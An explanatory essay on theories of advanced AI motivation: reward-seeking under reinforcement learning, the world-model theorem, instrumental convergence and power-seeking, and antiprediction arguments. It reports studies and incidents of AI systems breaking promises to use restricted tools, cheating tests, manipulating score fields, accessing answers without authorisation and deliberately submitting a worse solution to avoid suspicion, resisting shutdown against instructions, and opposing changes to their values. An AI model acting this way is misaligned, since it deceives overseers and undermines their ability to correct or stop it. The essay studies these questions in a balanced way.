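Companies now use reinforcement learning, a method of training with rewards, to turn language models into agents. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This does not by itself show that the resulting agent will be something like AIXI.

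In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against this conclusion in *Reward is not the optimization target*. AIXI uses reward in the calculation that selects each action, whereas in reinforcement learning the training program uses reward to adjust the network, which need not represent reward at all. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot rewarded for picking up rubbish. The robot might learn a routine for grabbing rubbish whenever some appears near the centre of its view. It would then collect plenty of reward but have no motive to tamper with the reward channel.

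Turner's argument removes a reason to expect trained systems to pursue reward, but some of them still might. A language model can learn from text how companies train models, and it may also learn to score highly by guessing what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in OpenAI's model o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

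Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They made two copies of it and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards some feature *f* while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the result as

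grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* − rate of *f* when the grader prefers the opposite.

A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always sides with the leadership has a gap of −100. If neither preference affects what the model does, the gap is about zero.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The gap was smaller for a version from early in training, which broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence tended to grow during training, while the influence of the other authorities changed comparatively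 little.

To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy showed its largest gap in favour of the authority it had learned to please. They also measured the gap in a version of the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

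This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but it comes mainly from one training run, in versions of o3 that had received no safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a project for a training course and doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

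A simple mathematical model called *Physics of RL* suggests why training might produce reward-seeking in some cases and not in others. It resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. If *p* is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, *R*₁ the average reward of those attempts and *R*₀ the average reward of the rest, then in its basic form the equation is

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀).

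If reasoning about reward kept a constant advantage, it would eventually take over even if it started out very rare. But both ways of working improve with practice, and the more common one gets more practice, so a simple routine may catch up before reward-seeking spreads. Skill at guessing what a grader wants may carry over from one type of task to another, while a routine for grabbing rubbish doesn't help with writing code. The model therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, if the skill does carry over. Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, such as that practice at one way of working never helps the other.

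*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on language models. If *Physics of RL* is right about the effect of variety, there is some reason to expect AGI built by present methods to seek reward, since a system that can do all human intellectual work will probably need varied training. But such training could also favour other motives, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out.

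Reward-seeking in this sense is also much weaker than what Ring and Orseau proved, because a model can adjust its answers to please a grader without trying to take control of it. A few observations are closer to wireheading. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, some language models learned to manipulate a score field that the experimenters had left accessible. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These cases show that models sometimes exploit the scoring process when they have access to it, but not that any model would give up everything else to control its reward, as Ring and Orseau's agents would.

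AIXI's behaviour follows from its definition, but whether an AGI behaves like AIXI depends on how people train it. So the claim that AGI will take control of its reward signal, which began as a theorem, is mostly about particular training methods.

### The world-model theorem

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained. It addresses an old dispute about whether an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal representation it can use to predict the results of its actions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it does not, because the world is its own best model and a robot can simply react to what it senses.

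The good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) seemed to refute this view two decades in advance, but Richens and colleagues point out that it proves much less than people usually claim. The theorem is usually quoted as proving that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. It actually shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model of the environment, but the policy could be to do the same thing in *every* situation. A heater stuck at full power might be the best regulator for a hut that is always freezing, but nobody would say that it contains a model of the weather.

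Richens and colleagues use a stricter definition. For them, a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another, with a limit on how wrong the estimates can be. They make these assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in.
- What happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and the probabilities never change.
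- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions to choose from.

The agent receives a goal and acts on it, always choosing the same action for the same goal and history. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent, where *δ* is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 10%, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

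Let *p* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem proves that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate *p̂* with an error of at most

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The proof uses a bet. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time, and that the agent has to press it 50 times. The agent's goal is to declare, through its first action, either that the door will open at most *k* times or that it will open more than *k* times, and then to be right. A competent agent declares "more than *k*" when *k* is 2, because the door will almost certainly open more than twice, and "at most *k*" when *k* is 40. If an observer repeats the bet with *k* rising from 0 to 50, a perfect agent switches its declaration at about 15, and the observer can divide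 15 by 50 to recover the probability of 30%.

An imperfect agent can switch only a little early or late, because choosing a clearly worse bet would exceed the limit on its failure rate. A goal with fifty presses has a depth of 101, since each press takes two sub-goals and the declaration takes one. With a failure rate of 10%, the bound puts the switch between 12 and 18, and the estimate between 24% and 36%. The observer can then repeat the procedure for every other state, action and outcome.

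The largest possible errors for an event with a true probability of 50% are as follows:

| Goal depth *n* | Error if *δ* = 10% | Error if *δ* = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

An error bound of 0.71 is useless, because a guess of 50% can never be wrong by more than 0.5. But for long tasks, even modest competence implies a world model. An agent that can pursue goals a thousand steps deep must have a fairly accurate one, even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

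The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the error can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the true value would require a depth of about 222,000. An agent could therefore be very competent at ordinary tasks and still have little idea how often an action causes a rare disaster.

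Richens and colleagues also proved that the conclusion fails for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, so nobody can recover the probabilities from its behaviour. This exception hardly matters for AGI, since much human intellectual work consists of long, multi-step tasks.

They tested the method on small artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents broke the theorem's assumptions, because they failed completely at some goals while doing well on average. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem. The theorem's strict condition on every goal may therefore be stronger than necessary, though an environment with 20 states is far simpler than the real world.

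### How much the theorem tells us about AGI

The real world does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Nobody sees all of it, and the probabilities change as technology and other people change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to randomness. More such extensions would strengthen the prediction that any AGI, whatever its design, will have learned a good deal about how the world works. This prediction does not depend on when AGI arrives, but it is not very surprising, since most people would expect a system that can do all human intellectual work to know what its actions are likely to cause.

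Richens and colleagues conclude from the theorem that there is no "model-free" way to build a general agent, and that training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it has to act in. If a domain is too chaotic or has too little data for anyone or anything to learn such a model, no agent can be reliably good at long tasks there without learning on the job.

Researchers use "world model" for many different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists models that predict how an environment will change, models that generate video, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. The theorem does not imply that AGI will contain any of these as a separate part. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, and argues that world modelling is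 a crucial missing piece in research on language-model agents. But if a sufficiently capable agent always has a world model in the theorem's sense, developers need not add one deliberately. They may still have good practical reasons to build a separate world model, such as learning from less data.

The theorem also does not show where in the agent the model is or whether the agent uses it to plan. It proves that one can reconstruct the probabilities from the agent's behaviour as a whole. This would be true even of an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history. An observer could recover the probabilities by looking up the relevant entries, although no part of the table would be a model and it would never plan anything.

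It also does not follow that people could read an AGI's world model. Richens and colleagues hope safety researchers can extract such models from capable agents and use them to check whether a plan is safe. Their method requires a list of the environment's states and actions, and then a series of bets for each combination of state, action and outcome. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such combinations, so with 50 attempts per bet the observer would need to give the agent about 100,000 goals. Nobody has a list of the states of the real world, and an AGI might divide the world into categories that people do not use.

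The agent in the theorem also receives its goals from outside, and it could use the same world model equally well for almost any of them. We can therefore infer very little about what an AGI will want from the fact that it will have a world model.

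## Predicting what an AI will want from what is useful to it

An AI's world model reveals little about what it wants, but some things are useful for almost any goal, such as time, money, computing power and continued operation. If an AI pursues whatever helps it achieve its goal, it will pursue these things, and people could predict this without knowing its final goal or when it will arrive. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of "instrumental convergence", that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones.

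The best-known argument of this kind is in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which predicts that AI systems will protect themselves, gather resources, and guard their goals against modification.

### What a chess robot would want

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk from 2008, makes the case using the example of a robot whose only goal is chess. Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it runs on neural networks or proves theorems.

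Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games a year for the next ten years. Staying on is then worth 10,000 wins and being switched off today is worth none, so the robot has a reason to keep its owner away from the switch. It would have this reason even if it had no fear of death and nobody had programmed it to resist.

The robot has a similar reason to keep its goal. It judges reprogramming by its present goal, so being made to care only about draughts would be as bad to it as shutdown, even though the reprogrammed robot would be satisfied with draughts.

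The robot would want to improve itself because a better algorithm would help it in every later game. Omohundro thinks attempts to prevent this would fail, since the robot would treat any barrier as one more problem to solve. For instance, if its designers made it averse to editing its own code, it might build a second machine to do the forbidden computations. But because a botched change could alter its goal, it would first want to understand in detail how it works.

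*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text by Omohundro, points out that the robot could also use more resources, such as computing power and money for chess books and tutors. It could make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one would matter less. Its goal gives it no reason to care who else needs the resources, so Omohundro expects it to behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

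Omohundro allows three exceptions to the rule that an AI will preserve its goal. An AI might have a goal that refers to itself, such as maximising the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. An AI whose goal takes up a lot of memory might delete parts that it never expects to need. In the third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an AI might serve its original goal by deliberately giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and letting its rivals see this so that they have good reason not to attack it.

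Real chess programs show that skill at achieving a goal is not enough to make a system resist being shut down. Stockfish plays far better than any human and has never tried to stop anyone from closing it. It chooses only among chess moves, and it has no representation of the computer it runs on or the person using it. Omohundro was writing about systems that can predict how their actions will affect the world and their own future, so Stockfish does not refute him. An AGI would be such a system, but the argument also assumes that the AI has a lasting goal concerning the future and that nothing else it cares about outweighs the benefit of resisting shutdown.

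### The weak claim and the strong claim

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of Omohundro's thesis. The weak claim is that an AI of a generic design *could* develop these drives. Each step makes the chess robot better at what its programmers asked for, so nothing in its original programming prevents the next step. The strong claim, that such an AI *very likely would* develop them, needs further assumptions.

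One of these assumptions is that an AI will turn itself into a consistent maximiser of a utility function. Omohundro expects this because inconsistent agents can lose resources and get nothing in return. Armstrong and colleagues reply that the change also has drawbacks. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes more computing than any real agent has, so the AI would get only part of the benefit. A maximiser will also sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes. An AI that does not fully understand its own values might therefore decide that writing them down as a utility function is too dangerous.

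Inconsistent agents also don't necessarily lose much. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they rarely keep falling for the same trick until they have nothing left. The pressure to be consistent is strongest where competitors look for weaknesses, and much weaker where agents have agreed to cooperate.

The strong claim also assumes that the drives will be powerful enough to override everything else. This is the part that matters most for safety, since an AI that would quite like more computing time is no threat if it would never hurt anyone to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point by separating three claims:

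1. Certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Many people want a salary, but few would rob a bank for money, and even fewer want to rule the world. Thorstad's first claim is enough for Armstrong and colleagues' weak claim. His second is close to their strong claim, and his third goes further.

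Armstrong and colleagues also mention some evidence in Omohundro's favour. Critics had often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and each time defenders of the thesis found a flaw in them. This suggests that the drives are hard to rule out with a simple design change, but it is little evidence of how often they would appear. Even if the strong claim is false, Armstrong and colleagues think the argument could serve as a simplified model, as supply and demand curves do in economics. Designers could then explain how and why their own AI would depart from it.

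### Whether capable agents must maximise a utility function

Omohundro illustrates inconsistent preferences with what philosophers call a money pump. A traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose the traveller starts in Memphis with $300 and will pay $10 for each move to a preferred city. The traveller pays to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and has $270 left. After ten laps, the traveller is back in Memphis with no money.

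No utility function can describe these preferences, because it would have to give Memphis a higher number than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis. Omohundro argues that competition in markets and evolution tends to remove such weaknesses once a rival exploits them, and that a self-improving AI would also remove those that no rival had found yet. In the limit, it would behave as if it maximised expected utility.

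To support this, Omohundro appeals to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, then it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
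- *Independence*: if the agent prefers *X* to *Y*, it also prefers a chance *p* of *X* to the same chance of *Y*, when the alternative in both cases is *Z*.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, then some gamble between *X* and *Z* is better than *Y*, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The theorem proves that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

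Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × *u*(*x*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *x*ᵢ. For instance, if a chess program gives a win 1, a draw 0.6 and a loss 0, it will take a certain draw over an even chance of winning or losing, because 0.6 is more than 0.5.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve money pumps or prove that an agent who violates an axiom will lose anything. Many writers on AI have nevertheless claimed that some "coherence theorem" proves this, and Armstrong and colleagues describe von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that way. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems people usually cite and found that none of them proves it.

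Thornley mainly challenges the assumption of completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg and the dollar. Many people would still have no preference, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with a preferential gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

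Such agents can fall into a money pump, but they can also avoid it. Suppose an agent owns the egg and $10. It swaps them for the album, since it has no preference either way, and later swaps the album for the egg alone, for the same reason. It has lost $10 for nothing. But its preferences didn't require the second swap. It could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and $10, it would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this policy protects an agent from every money pump of this kind without making it act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can think ahead.

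The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied with a theorem about an agent that names a price for moving between any two states of the world. If no series of trades can drain money from this agent, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Shah had also noted that an agent that can always name a price has complete preferences by assumption. By the end of the exchange they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made the mistake. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states one version of the general claim precisely and proves that it is false.

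Incomplete preferences could substantially affect Omohundro's drives. If an AI had a preferential gap between early and late shutdown, it might not be willing to give up anything to change when it was shut down. Nobody has shown that AGI will have such gaps, but the theorems do not rule them out.

Shah had earlier raised a different objection, that maximising *some* utility function is too easy. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to each twitch it actually makes and 0 to anything else it might have done. Yet it gathers no resources and does not resist being switched off. A similar function can be constructed for any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the point and concludes that coherence does not logically require an agent to be goal-directed. So even if every capable agent maximised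 a utility function, Omohundro's drives would not follow from that alone.

The usual reply is to restrict what the utility function can be about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers an agent that values only the final state of the world. Such an agent cannot value a twitch for its own sake, so many patterns of behaviour are inconsistent with maximising its utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence still creates some pressure towards consistently bringing about favoured outcomes, even if it does not guarantee this.

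These replies help Omohundro only if AGI will care mainly about how the world turns out. There are good reasons to expect that it will to some degree, since companies train AI agents on tasks where a grader checks the result, and customers pay for results. These facts about how people build AI make the strong claim more plausible for systems trained this way, but they don't support a claim about every capable agent.

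### Whether most goals favour power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) assumed an agent that maximises reward perfectly and asked how many possible reward functions would lead it to avoid shutdown.

A cut-down version of their example shows how the argument works. An agent can accept shutdown, which is permanent, or enter a room where it can settle in either of two places, A and B. It cares about its average reward in the long run. Suppose the rewards for the three final states are 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which state has which. There are six possibilities:

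| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

The agent does best by entering the room in four cases out of six, because the room contains two of the three final states. Turner and colleagues proved that something similar holds for any reward function in a large class of environments. If one lists every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states, at least as many of these assignments favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raised the share favouring avoiding shutdown from at least half to at least three-quarters in the original example, which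 has an extra place where the agent can settle. The paper also suggests that in the video game *Pac-Man*, where staying alive leads to a huge number of possible endings, perhaps one reward function in a million would favour dying at once.

They also gave a definition of power, as the average ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *s* is the agent's current state and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in it. The discount rate *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values reward at each step compared with the step before. *V*\* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the current reward, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front converts the total into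 a reward per step.

If each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets one random reward forever. Place A has a power of 2/3 if the agent can either stay or move to B, because the better of two random rewards averages 2/3. In this sense, an agent that avoids shutdown is seeking power.

The theorem applies to optimal agents in a world with finitely many states, all of which they can observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to more realistic agents, but they did not prove this. They also conjecture that optimal agents with a long time horizon would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but admit they do not know when power-seeking, as they define it, would disempower anyone. They count every assignment of rewards equally, although AI designers do not choose rewards at random.

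Thorstad's criticisms focus on that last point. Suppose somebody values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the two numbers, we get someone who would rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of reassigning the values favour a crime. But this does not make the original person any more likely to commit one, because upbringing and moral learning do not produce values at random. Likewise, we can infer little about an AI from the number of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown, unless its training could easily have produced any of them.

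Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. With 100 Dreamland states and two places in the room, a Dreamland state is best under about 98% of the ways of assigning distinct rewards. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, which would give people an easy way to contain dangerous AIs. A defender could answer that a sensible agent would see the Dreamland states as similar and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this reply reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the state-counting method that produced the original result.

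An agent that seeks power in Turner and colleagues' sense may still be harmless. An AI that wanted to save the whales would also try to put itself in a better position to do so. Its effect on people would depend on what else it valued, which the theorem does not specify.

Thorstad's argument that advanced AIs will learn morality well enough to reject catastrophic plans is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. This shows that a language model can recognise a monstrous plan when somebody describes it, but not how it will act during a long task of its own. OpenAI's o3 sometimes broke promises when it had learned that its grader would reward the result.

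The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more mixed conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*, which asks what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Gallow found biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving the agent's present desires, and keeping more choices open for later. The bias towards preserving desires supports part of Omohundro's thesis, but Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources or power. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

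*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the original idea. Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance and rules none out, and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. However, it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options offers more power without knowing something about its goals. For example, whether an AI would gain more power by controlling a bank or a newspaper could depend on what it wants to achieve.

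This problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power. If one option would let an agent bring about any outcome, no other option can be better for it, whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This partly supports the strong claim in the case that worries people most. But the argument assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and it leaves out the downsides of seizing power, which could include harm to things the agent values.

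### Experiments on language models

According to the theory, whether the strong claim holds depends on what real AI systems are like, so experiments on present models are relevant. Some test whether models are becoming the consistent agents the argument assumes.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a collection of 500, which included receiving money and events affecting other people. They asked each question with the options in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers, allowing for some randomness. A model choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle, like the traveller's, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Larger models' answers also fitted a utility function better, and the values they gave to lotteries came closer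 to the expected utility of the outcomes. In open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

This supports one premise of the strong claim, that more capable systems have more consistent preferences. Larger models in the study were also more opposed to changes in their values, which fits Omohundro's prediction about goal preservation. But these results come mostly from answers to hypothetical questions. A model could learn a consistent ranking from human writing without acting on it over a long task. Forcing a model to choose also makes preferential gaps hard to detect, because a model with a gap still has to name one option.

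Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) looked at how models fail, in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran models repeatedly on the same problems, including science questions and programming tasks, and split the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that repeats from one attempt to the next, while variance is the part that changes. They defined

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Incoherence would be near 0 for an AI that skilfully pursued the wrong goal, because it would make the same kind of error each time, and 1 for an AI whose errors were all random. In all the tasks and leading models measured, errors became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy problems, but on hard problems they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less.

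These results count against the strong claim, at least for the models tested, because gathering resources or avoiding shutdown would usually take a long series of well-coordinated actions. However, incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 30 to 2 and variance from 10 to 3, incoherence rises from 25% to 60%, although total error falls from 40 to 5. Random mistakes are also compatible with a steady goal, just as a chess player who always wants to win can still blunder in a different way in every game.

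*Shutdown resistance in large language models* (Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, 2025) put models in a position to protect themselves, which neither earlier study did. The models worked through a series of simple problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. They could let this happen or interfere with the shutdown mechanism. Several leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered even when instructed not to, and in one setting the rate reached 97%.

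This is strong evidence for the weak claim. Nobody had asked the models to protect themselves, and interfering with shutdown let them finish their task, just as staying on lets the chess robot win more games. The result is much weaker evidence for the strong claim, because how often models interfered varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instructions. Some of this variation may reflect confusion about which instruction took priority. But models were also more likely to resist when the wording drew attention to their own survival, and the goal of finishing a few simple problems does not easily explain that. They may have been following a pattern learned from human writing, in which characters facing death usually fight it.

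## Arguing from the range of possible minds

One can also predict what AGI will be like from how common a feature is among all the minds that could exist. If nearly all of them lack some human trait, AGI will probably lack it too. This argument leaves out details of how an AI came about, such as the stories about people facing death that may explain why some language models resisted shutdown.

### Antipredictions

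Yudkowsky described this way of reasoning in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, using a story about a new lottery in Australia. A reporter asked a man in the street what he thought his odds of winning were, and he answered, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't." The two outcomes sounded equally simple to him, but only one of millions of possible combinations of balls would make him a winner. So one can confidently say "you won't win" while knowing nothing about the draw.

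Yudkowsky calls this kind of statement an antiprediction. *Antiprediction*, by Nesov, Yudkowsky and colleagues, defines it as a confident statement that sounds startling but is close to what one would conclude by spreading probability evenly over the possibilities. It sounds startling only because people pay so much attention to one small region of those possibilities.

Aliens on television usually have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. Predicting that real aliens won't look like that rules out only a tiny fraction of possible bodies. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about minds. He thinks "aliens won't have a sense of humour" rules out only the narrow region of possible minds where humour exists. It sounds like a specific claim about something missing because everyone we know has a sense of humour.

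The post also applies the method to how long an AI would take to improve itself from below human level to far above it. On a logarithmic scale from the shortest times in physics to the age of the universe, the range between a week and a century covers only a small part. The AI will therefore probably take less than a week or more than a century. Yudkowsky then settles on less than a week because a faster AI would overtake any slow one. He admits that this version of the argument is naive.

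### How the weighting decides the answer

An antiprediction is a claim about a share of possibilities, and we can write it as

Pr(*F*) = Σₘ *w*(*m*) × *F*(*m*),

where *m* runs over all possible minds and *F*(*m*) is 1 if a mind has the feature and 0 if it does not. The weight *w*(*m*) is the probability that the mind we get will be *m*, so the weights add up to 1. The *principle of indifference* tells us to give every possibility the same weight when we have no reason to favour any. This works for a lottery because the machine really does make every combination equally likely. For minds, it is unclear even what the separate possibilities are.

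Yudkowsky's example about speed shows how much depends on this. Suppose we know only that the AI's rise will take between one second and 1,000 years. We could treat every year as equally likely, or every tenfold increase in time:

| Time taken | Equal weight for every year | Equal weight for every tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a week | 0.002% | 55% |
| A week to a century | 10% | 35% |
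| A century to 1,000 years | 90% | 10% |

Both weightings are "indifferent", yet the first makes a rise within a week almost impossible and the second makes it more likely than not. The end points also matter, since on Yudkowsky's much longer scale the share between a week and a century drops from 35% to about 6%.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two end points at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how the line is chosen,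 and the post argues that the same is true of a "random" superintelligence.

A commenter replied that the exact weighting hardly matters, because goals friendly to humans will get a tiny share under almost any weighting unless someone builds very specific information into it. The post's author answered that only a minute fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time because they are useful on land. Training an AI also puts a lot of specific information into the result, so the dispute is about whether it puts in the right information.

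Carl Shulman had raised an early form of this objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He argued that useful traits will turn up in many different minds, and that humans probably have a good portion of them. Rhyme, for example, makes a poem easier to remember for any creature that associates words with similar sounds, even though it looks like a human quirk. Another commenter answered that there are probably many other ways to solve whatever problem humour solves, and that a mind with no social life might not benefit from humour at all. Neither could say how common humour would be, but Shulman's point applies to many other traits. If some process selects minds for what they can do, we should give more weight to the designs it favours, however rare they are among all possible minds.

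### From possible goals to probable ones

The same distinction applies to what an AI could want and what it probably will want. Bostrom's 2012 *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, an AI could be brilliant and care only about making paperclips. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) describes this as logical independence, meaning that a system of any intelligence can have any goal, including a catastrophic one, without contradiction.

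This implies that such minds are possible, but doesn't establish how likely they are. The thesis would be true whether 99% or 1% of the AGIs that people might build were kind. Similarly, a pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack is nearly always sorted by suit.

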